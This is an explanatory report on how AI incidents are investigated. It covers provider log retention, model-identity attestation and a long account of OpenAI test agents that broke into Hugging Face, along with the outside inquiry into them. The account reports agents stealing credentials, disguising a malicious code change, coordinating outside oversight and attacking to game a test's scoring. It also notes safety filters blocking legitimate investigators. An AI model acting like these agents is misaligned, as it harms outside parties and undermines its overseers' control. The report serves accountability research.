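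Businesses have good reasons to want their data deleted. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions the financial records, health data and confidential plans that its customers handle, and their duties to the people they serve. More than 100 businesses advised Anthropic on the same problem, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Many of them work under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Each additional company that stores their data also requires them to sign new contracts and notify their own customers. Deleting logs also removes the risk that they will leak later.

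Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and answers from the Fable and Mythos families, the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, for at least 30 days by default. The purpose is to catch misuse, and any benefit to incident investigators is a by-product. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, which is hard to detect from any single request. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

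Many regulated customers found even this difficult to accept, and Anthropic now lets eligible ones use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time. Its longer-term solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Its automated checks look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

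Customer-held logs are clearly better than zero retention for a firm investigating its own assistant, because the firm can read them. But if a client has a claim against that firm, the client's opponent holds the evidence. A provider such as OpenAI would also be in the unfamiliar position of having to ask the customer for the conversation to find out why its own model had failed.

Ezell and colleagues propose a different compromise, in which developers and deployers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. They suggest longer periods from the start for riskier uses, such as helping people with financial decisions or making purchases through their accounts. They would also restrict who qualifies for zero retention, mainly to prevent misuse. Their proposal would cover the financial firm's assistant before anyone had noticed a fault,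 whereas a rule limited to flagged conversations probably would not. But the riskiest uses often involve the most private data, so the people whose records most need protection would have them stored the longest. Strict access controls reduce the risk to their privacy but do not remove it.

### Models and documents that change

A preserved log can still be misleading if the system behind it has changed. Providers often offer a model under a rolling name, which always points to the latest version, as well as under dated names for fixed versions. A deployer that uses the rolling name may record the same label before and after an update. Using a dated name helps, but parts of the system around the model can still change. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose system prompt Anthropic changed in September 2024 to alter how the model discussed events after its training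 data ended. They recommend that developers keep a change log for each version, covering the training data, feedback and learning methods as well as the surrounding software.

Resellers may also substitute a cheaper model, or a compressed copy that stores each weight with less precision. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial resellers in which 45.83% of the services tested failed an identity check. These figures show that a model's name in a log is weak evidence of which model answered, though they do not show how often OpenAI or Anthropic change their own models without notice.

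When a provider retires a model, investigators who can only send it prompts can no longer test it, even if the provider keeps the weights. The same happens when a provider withdraws a model after an incident, as OpenAI did with its research model after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI also shut down its Videos API, a service for generating video, on 24 September 2026. Its earlier documentation gave customers 48 hours to download a video and said the company would then keep it for 30 days to monitor abuse. Providers can release new models without retiring older ones. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026 and still offers all three.

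Document stores change for more ordinary reasons. In the financial firm's case, an employee might find the suspicious document and delete it to protect clients. Anyone who copies the store after that can't test whether the document caused the steering. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise deployers to freeze a dated copy of the store along with the logs and configuration. But the copy shows only what the store contained at that moment, and the assistant may have read an earlier version. If OpenAI hosts the store, a deleted store may still be recoverable, because the company removes deleted stores from its servers only after 30 days.

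### What a failed replay proves

An investigator who doubts a transcript will naturally resend the request to see whether the fault returns. If the fault appears on average once in 1,000 independent runs, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that 100 runs will all miss it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 runs, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05.

Suppose the investigator initially considers it equally likely that the provider has removed the fault since the incident or that the model is unchanged. A hundred clean runs are certain if the fault is gone and 90% likely if the model is unchanged, so they raise the probability that the provider removed the fault only from 50% to about 52.5%. Three thousand clean runs would raise it to about 95%, but would take 100 hours if run one after another at two minutes each.

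Any conclusion from rerunning the assistant depends on having recreated the original conditions. If the assistant originally read a document that is no longer in the document store, the fault may never recur, even with the same model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other conditions that can matter, including the state of the tools and the hidden routing of requests between models. The true rate of the fault is also usually unknown. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a fault that occurs as often as three times in 100, and also with one that never occurred, so investigators cannot conclude from them that the provider changed the model or that the victim invented the answer.

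Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most likely next word each time, which reduces randomness but may not remove it. In a pilot for a study of model identity, Bruckner required only that 90% of the test prompts produce repeatable one-word answers at that setting. In a long answer or a task with many steps, one different word early on can change everything that follows.

### Proving which model answered

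Many of these doubts would disappear if each answer came with model version attestation. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's full definition, this is proof of the model's version, its configuration, the state of any document store and the serving context. Researchers have worked on parts of this, but nobody has yet built all of it.

Guan's AEX is a design for signed receipts. The customer's software asks for a receipt when it sends a request, and can include a random number so that nobody can pass off an old receipt as a new one. The issuer, which could be the provider, converts the request to a standard form so that differences in spacing do not matter, then computes its hash. It does the same for the answer, signs a statement linking the two hashes with a private key, and attaches the signature to the answer. When an answer arrives in pieces, each piece's hash feeds into the next, so a missing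 or reordered piece breaks the chain. Anyone with the request, the answer and the issuer's public key, including an auditor months later, can check the receipt.

With such a receipt, the provider could not plausibly deny the transcript, and the firm could not alter it unnoticed. But Guan acknowledges that the receipt would not prove which weights produced the answer, or rule out hidden prompts or a dishonest issuer. The provider's signature would cover any model name in the answer, but that name could still be false. Guan has tested a prototype only with simulated services.

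Some processors include trusted hardware, a sealed area that can sign a hash of the software loaded into it. If that hash also covered the weights and settings, an outsider could match it to a particular version of the model and would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The firm would still have to hash its own document store.

A cryptographic proof of the computation would require less trust but far more computing. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation. At that rate, an answer that took ten seconds to compute would take about 3 to 28 hours to prove.

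The same paper proposes a method with less overhead. For each answer, the provider records a summary of the model's internal activity and publishes a hash that commits it to that summary, before it knows whether anyone will check. If the provider used a substitute model, the activity should look wrong when a verifier later asks to see it. Producing the right activity would require running the real model, so the provider would save nothing by cheating. The commitment adds at most 2.1% overhead when the server handles 32 requests at a time, and takes up 224 bytes per request. An incident investigator would still depend on someone having kept the data needed to open the commitment.

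Statistical tests need the least cooperation. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Each model strongly favors certain answers, and these preferences differ between models, so the pattern of answers can help identify a model. With the full set of 40 prompts, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. With eight prompts and about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. The full set cost an average of $0.21 per model.

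These error rates are low enough for screening but too high to support an accusation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 services secretly use a substitute. The full test would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 66 of the other 900, so about two in five alarms would be false. Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, and an incident may well involve one. As with Model Equality Testing, an investigator can check an earlier date only if someone saved answers at the time. At Bruckner's average price, a deployer could take a fingerprint every week for about $11 a year.

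*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a test that also has to be set up in advance. An outside auditor gives each model a hidden statistical mark that appears in its released summaries, and sets the detection threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. A verifier with the auditor's secret key can then check a summary without seeing the provider's logs. The paper defines a model's identity as its family and size, so the test can catch a small Qwen model sold as a larger Llama, but it is not designed to detect an update that changes neither. Such an update is the more likely problem when an investigator deals directly with the provider.

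### Asking for preservation without a court

Until receipts of this kind exist, an investigator's best protection is to ask the provider to stop deleting the relevant conversations. This preservation request can be a simple letter, and it does not have to ask for the evidence itself. A provider can grant it more easily because it can set aside a few conversations without showing them to anyone. The request also answers much of the privacy objection, because other customers' data still expires as usual.

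The providers' policies allow them to pause deletion when asked, but leave the decision to them. Anthropic may keep consumer chats to resolve disputes, and OpenAI may keep API logs where that is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. Their retention rules do not set a deadline for answering a request or require the company to confirm that it has stopped deletion.

A useful request identifies the account, the conversation and the time, including the time zone. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI can use a conversation's ID to find its logs. The request should also name items that an ordinary export might omit, such as the raw reasoning, the exact model version, and the system prompt and filters in use at the time. If the deployer accessed the model through a cloud platform, a separate letter should go to the platform.

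Submitting feedback is a quicker way for users to get a chat preserved, though providers did not design it for this purpose. Anthropic keeps the data associated with a feedback submission for five years, even when the user only clicks the thumbs-down button. Google keeps Gemini feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, but disconnects reviewed material from the user's account, which could make it hard to find again. Feedback is therefore worth sending alongside a letter and a saved copy of the chat.

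Meanwhile, the deployer can preserve what it controls by exporting its own logs, copying the document store before anyone cleans it, and recording a hash of each file. On Google Cloud it can also turn on request and response logging, which is off by default and captures only later activity. In the financial firm's case, a letter on 14 April that the provider honoured would have saved the log from 15 March onwards, even if the two companies then argued for months about who could read it.

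## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of voluntary disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and neither did OpenAI for about a week. OpenAI then identified itself, published its own account and let three outside researchers read the agents' raw reasoning. The case is therefore a good test of what investigators can get from a provider that cooperates by choice.

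### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, a few days after detecting the intrusion. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's staff used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which let them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but wrote that they did not know which model the system used. It could be a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed, they wrote, or a downloadable model with no restrictions.

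This difference matters a great deal to an investigator because only a hosted model leaves records with a provider. Hugging Face could not tell whether there was any company to ask, so it had nowhere to send a preservation letter. In fact, a provider's own test had got out of control, a third possibility that Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention. The identification methods that White and colleagues tested would probably not have helped, because their classifiers choose among models they were trained to recognize, and most of these agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI had never released.

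Hugging Face also needed the providers' help to analyze the attack, and at first did not get it. When its staff gave the attack logs to commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on their own servers.

On 29 July Hugging Face published a longer timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, explains that while fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. It then matched these logs with its own platform records. Few victims can count on getting an attacker's logs. OpenAI also contributed to the timeline, as Fortune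 (2026) reported.

Even with all this, Hugging Face could only infer the agents' motive. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Hugging Face believed they had broken in to steal the solutions. The only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, which fitted that explanation. But agents trying to find out how the test was marked might well have opened the same files.

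### How OpenAI found out

The agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, nothing at that point connected the alert to Hugging Face.

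OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, which required records from both companies. OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack. Its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same incident.

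Hugging Face therefore had a clue that pointed to OpenAI, though the technical report does not give the date of the discovery. A server name in a log is weak evidence by itself, since an intruder could have been using OpenAI's systems without permission. The matching credentials made the link much stronger, and only OpenAI could then confirm which models had been running. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

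The delay between the intrusion and the announcement was not simply withholding. OpenAI spoke within about a day of making the connection, and if it had been hiding its part in the attack, it would have had little reason to ask Hugging Face on 17 July whether it had been affected. Most of the evidence for what OpenAI knew, and when, still comes from OpenAI's own report.

That report also lists earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that an internal system had been compromised at administrator level. They repaired it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.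 The company knew that its test agents were misbehaving inside its own network, but not that they had attacked anyone else.

A disclosure duty that starts when a provider learns that it has harmed an outsider would have started on 20 July. A duty that covers near misses might have started on 5 July or even in May, before anybody had broken into Hugging Face. But someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise the near miss, and the company says that the people in charge of the July response did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

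The repair also destroyed some evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that rebuilding the affected system cleared the messages the agents had left there. The technical report adds that staff preserved the old system's storage, so a copy may survive, but the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

OpenAI released the rest of its account in stages. Its statement of 21 July named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "even more capable pre-release model", which could easily have meant the company's next product. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days later Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was among those calling for far more detail. On 28 July OpenAI said the second model was an internal research prototype it had never planned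 to release, and disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. A conference talk followed on 5 August and the 37-page technical report on 26 August.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was nearly all text. It omitted the exact prompt that OpenAI's agents had received and the sample messages that its staff had shown at the conference. OpenAI had no obligation to match Hugging Face's standard of evidence.

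### The terms of the outside inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate on its premises. Two came from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation as well as its findings. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, but the researchers got six, over three visits that finished on 16 August.

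OpenAI chose the period under investigation, which ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material that the researchers saw dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them or only tested them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
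5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The agreed period ended on 13 July, although the agents went on compromising OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July. The researchers also could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, although METR's general proposal for such inquiries includes all three.

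The last of these exclusions left out training, the deepest kind of cause, which OpenAI examined itself. OpenAI found that in a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this may have made the prototype more likely to do the same in July. The explanation is plausible and unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it. But nobody outside OpenAI has checked it, and the researchers' report notes that OpenAI removed some details about how the prototype was trained and used.

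About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this prototype, which the researchers could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own staff could not use it either. There was a good safety reason for this, since the model had just attacked another company. But it meant that the researchers could read why an agent seemed to have done something, but could not test that explanation by changing the instructions and running the agent again. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted weights, a later investigator could in principle run that test.

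The researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for datasets, which OpenAI's staff assembled, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty, and they paraphrased others. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust the researchers on this, but the researchers saw the missing material and do not work for OpenAI.

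METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. Money was probably a smaller threat to the inquiry's independence than the wish to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might make other companies less willing to bring in outsiders after an incident, and that this concern affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Any investigator who depends on a provider's consent would have the same concern.

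The two reports of 26 August are also not independent confirmations of each other. OpenAI's report drew partly on the researchers' findings. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

### How more transcripts changed the findings

The first set of data was much too small, and the researchers needed two visits to find out by how much. Each transcript contains the actions and raw reasoning of a single agent's run.

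| Visit | Material | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions, because the researchers did not know how OpenAI had selected the data or what was missing |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, with more time and more interviews | A better picture of the agents' reasoning and the kinds of message they sent, but not of how sophisticated their cooperation was |
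| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones, for a total of about 1,300 | A chronology of the attack and of the large joint projects behind it |

The researchers could measure what was missing because OpenAI had given them both the transcripts and a separate record of the messages that the agents sent one another. If the transcripts were complete, every message would also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of these to a transcript.

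Three out of 15 is a rough estimate, compatible with a true share of about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched again and found six of the 15. It then searched for around 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for matches the search had missed. About 70% of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the data the researchers had used for their first two drafts.

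OpenAI's selection method helps explain the gap. It had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it included every run that matched a search for the agents' main message channel. When the researchers repeated their test on the new set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the likely author of six more. Because many transcripts were missing small parts, they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on that channel.

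The extra material added detail and corrected mistakes. The researchers had thought that a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name for an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They could now show that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some of the agents' records were unreliable, and the researchers could not rule out problems they had missed.

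The raw reasoning also changed the account of the agents' motive. Both Hugging Face's timeline and OpenAI's statement of 21 July had described an attempt to steal solutions. The transcripts showed that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because they wrongly believed that it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

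A company that believed the first account might concentrate on keeping test solutions out of agents' reach, while one that believed the second might examine the tasks themselves. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and they found that agents with impossible tasks looked hardest for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers.

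The researchers could not compel OpenAI to give them the fuller set of data. On 3 August they sent the company a list of what they needed to be confident they had seen everything relevant, and said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI at first chose that option because assembling the data would take considerable extra time. In the next draft, the researchers wrote that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI checked the estimate, gathered a larger set and invited them back. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's workflow, the last step when a provider will not fill a gap is to note it in the report. Here the note seems to have helped persuade OpenAI to provide more data, probably because the company wanted a report that people would believe.

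### An OpenAI model as the analyst

The researchers could read only a small part of what they received. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). One million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 working years.

They therefore gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Like Hugging Face, they first ran into the safety filters, but OpenAI switched these off for them and raised their rate limits. Copies of the model searched the transcripts, labelled behaviour and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, from which the researchers picked passages to check by hand.

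The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no case of the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

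Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the inquiry as a real test of whether people can use AI to counter a rogue AI, and argues that the attempt fell short. Wijk and colleagues are less pessimistic. They expect that a careful person with enough time would have made few of these errors, but they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without the model. The schedule, which the provider controlled, was therefore part of the problem.

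Using a different company's model would reduce the risk that the analyst favours models like itself, but OpenAI would then have to send its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could avoid that by running a downloadable model on its own premises, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. That model might be less capable, and the researchers would need time to set it up.

### What carries over from an internal test

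The intrusion happened during internal testing, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. OpenAI had written or chosen the agents' instructions, knew which model each one was running on, and still had their raw reasoning. Because no deployer or customer was using the agents, OpenAI could hand over more than a thousand transcripts without exposing customers' conversations, although some transcripts may have contained material taken from Hugging Face.

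With a deployed assistant, such as the financial firm's, the evidence would probably be thinner and split between two companies, and clients' privacy would be a stronger reason to refuse to share it. The amount of evidence OpenAI shared is therefore a poor guide to what an investigator should expect after an ordinary product failure.

The deployed case is easier in another respect. The firm knows whose model it rents and has at least some logs of its own, while a stranger harmed by an internal test has no contract or account number and may not know which company to contact.

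The same completeness check would work well for the financial firm, which could draw 100 requests at random from its own log and count how many appear in the provider's export. If 30 are missing, the firm knows the export is incomplete, even if it cannot tell why. An investigator should also ask how the provider selected the records, because a search for obvious signs of harm will tend to miss the events that led to the harm.

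### Precedent and objections

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". That view is defensible, because OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own investigation was still under way, showed them raw reasoning that its customers never see, and provided more data when they showed that the first set was inadequate. Without their report, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why its agents acted as they did.

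Critics objected to the investigation's narrow scope, and their objection is strong because OpenAI set the limits. It chose the dates, agreed to the questions, assembled the data and could redact the result, and it could have declined to hold an inquiry at all. The researchers disclosed these conditions carefully, so nobody who reads the whole report should be misled. But OpenAI's summary calls the investigation independent without mentioning the conditions, so someone who read only the summary would not learn about them.

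An example of what a narrow scope can miss emerged within ten days. On 4 September Reuters reported that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* calls the evidence that the agents were OpenAI's circumstantial. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many others use. The activity dated from May, and OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) adds that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses connected with OpenAI.

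OpenAI told Reuters that it had acted in good faith, and that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The wiki activity was outside the report's subject, but the three researchers had been barred from asking whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern. An earlier episode of OpenAI's agents misusing an outside website would have been clearly relevant to that question. TNW criticised OpenAI for publishing general categories of risk while withholding specific instances. By then, fifteen state attorneys general had ordered the company to preserve its evidence about Hugging Face.

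Volunteers kept looking and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and much of the activity lacked independent confirmation. Like Hugging Face on 16 July, the volunteers could read what the agents had posted but usually could not tell which company was running them. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and it promised a framework for disclosing similar events in the following weeks.

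The owners of these sites also had much less contact with OpenAI than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face got a joint investigation and early access to OpenAI's security tools. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch.

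## Standing agreements between providers and outside investigators

The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face intrusion had to settle their terms with OpenAI after it happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed agreements that give outside assessors access before an incident occurs. These embedded assessors work for another organisation but spend weeks or months inside the provider, using some of its internal systems. If an incident occurs while they are there, they may already have the equipment, permissions and contacts that another investigator would have to request.

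### How the terms have loosened

A year earlier, outside testers had much weaker rights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with them. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work and had to keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers could not freely explain what they had agreed to leave out.

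Such testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, because testers who saw only finished models would never have seen the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack.

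In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and said their tasks would include reporting incidents. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

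The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR may publish analyses of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the most restricted level need its approval to publish.

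OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September, but the access that followed was narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, also says that the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's.

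The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements. Most of the Apollo terms come from statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Who sets the questions | METR publishes its own analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards | Agreed scope: four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control | Agreed scope: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
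| What assessors can see | Most internal tools and systems, but no customer data or privileged legal material, and normally no model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with staff | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within set categories | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information |
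| Who pays | METR took no payment for its November report but used free tokens | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace |
| Are incidents covered? | Yes | Attempts at subversion during internal use | Only indirectly, through past transcripts |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may remove, though METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

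The exclusion of customer data seriously limits incident investigations. If the financial firm's assistant ran on Claude, the conversations in which it steered clients would probably count as customer data, and METR's team could not read them. The team could still look for a fault in the model's training, which the firm cannot see. The team is therefore better placed to investigate an accident inside Anthropic than a failure in a product someone else built on Claude.

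Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under these terms, an assessor who had found warning signs in the Hugging Face prototype could have told the committee but not the public.

Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This lets OpenAI hold back an awkward remark, but it also protects readers from hearsay. A formal statement from the company is better evidence than one engineer's recollection. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights of this kind "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement.

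METR's agreement with OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR chooses its priorities within that run and can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

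### What redaction can remove

METR's recent work at Anthropic went much deeper than the inquiry at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Their time came to about 27 person-weeks, whereas the three researchers at OpenAI had at most 18 person-days on site.

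METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of Anthropic's research, not an incident, but it shows how redaction works in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions, including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

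Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, although its announcement three weeks earlier had limited removals to set categories. The difference may be because the work began in August under older terms. Readers of an assessor's report should therefore check the terms printed in it rather than rely on the provider's general announcement.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and Anthropic declined. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again on 4 December, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing trade secrets but argued that a parliamentary committee could still read them in confidence.

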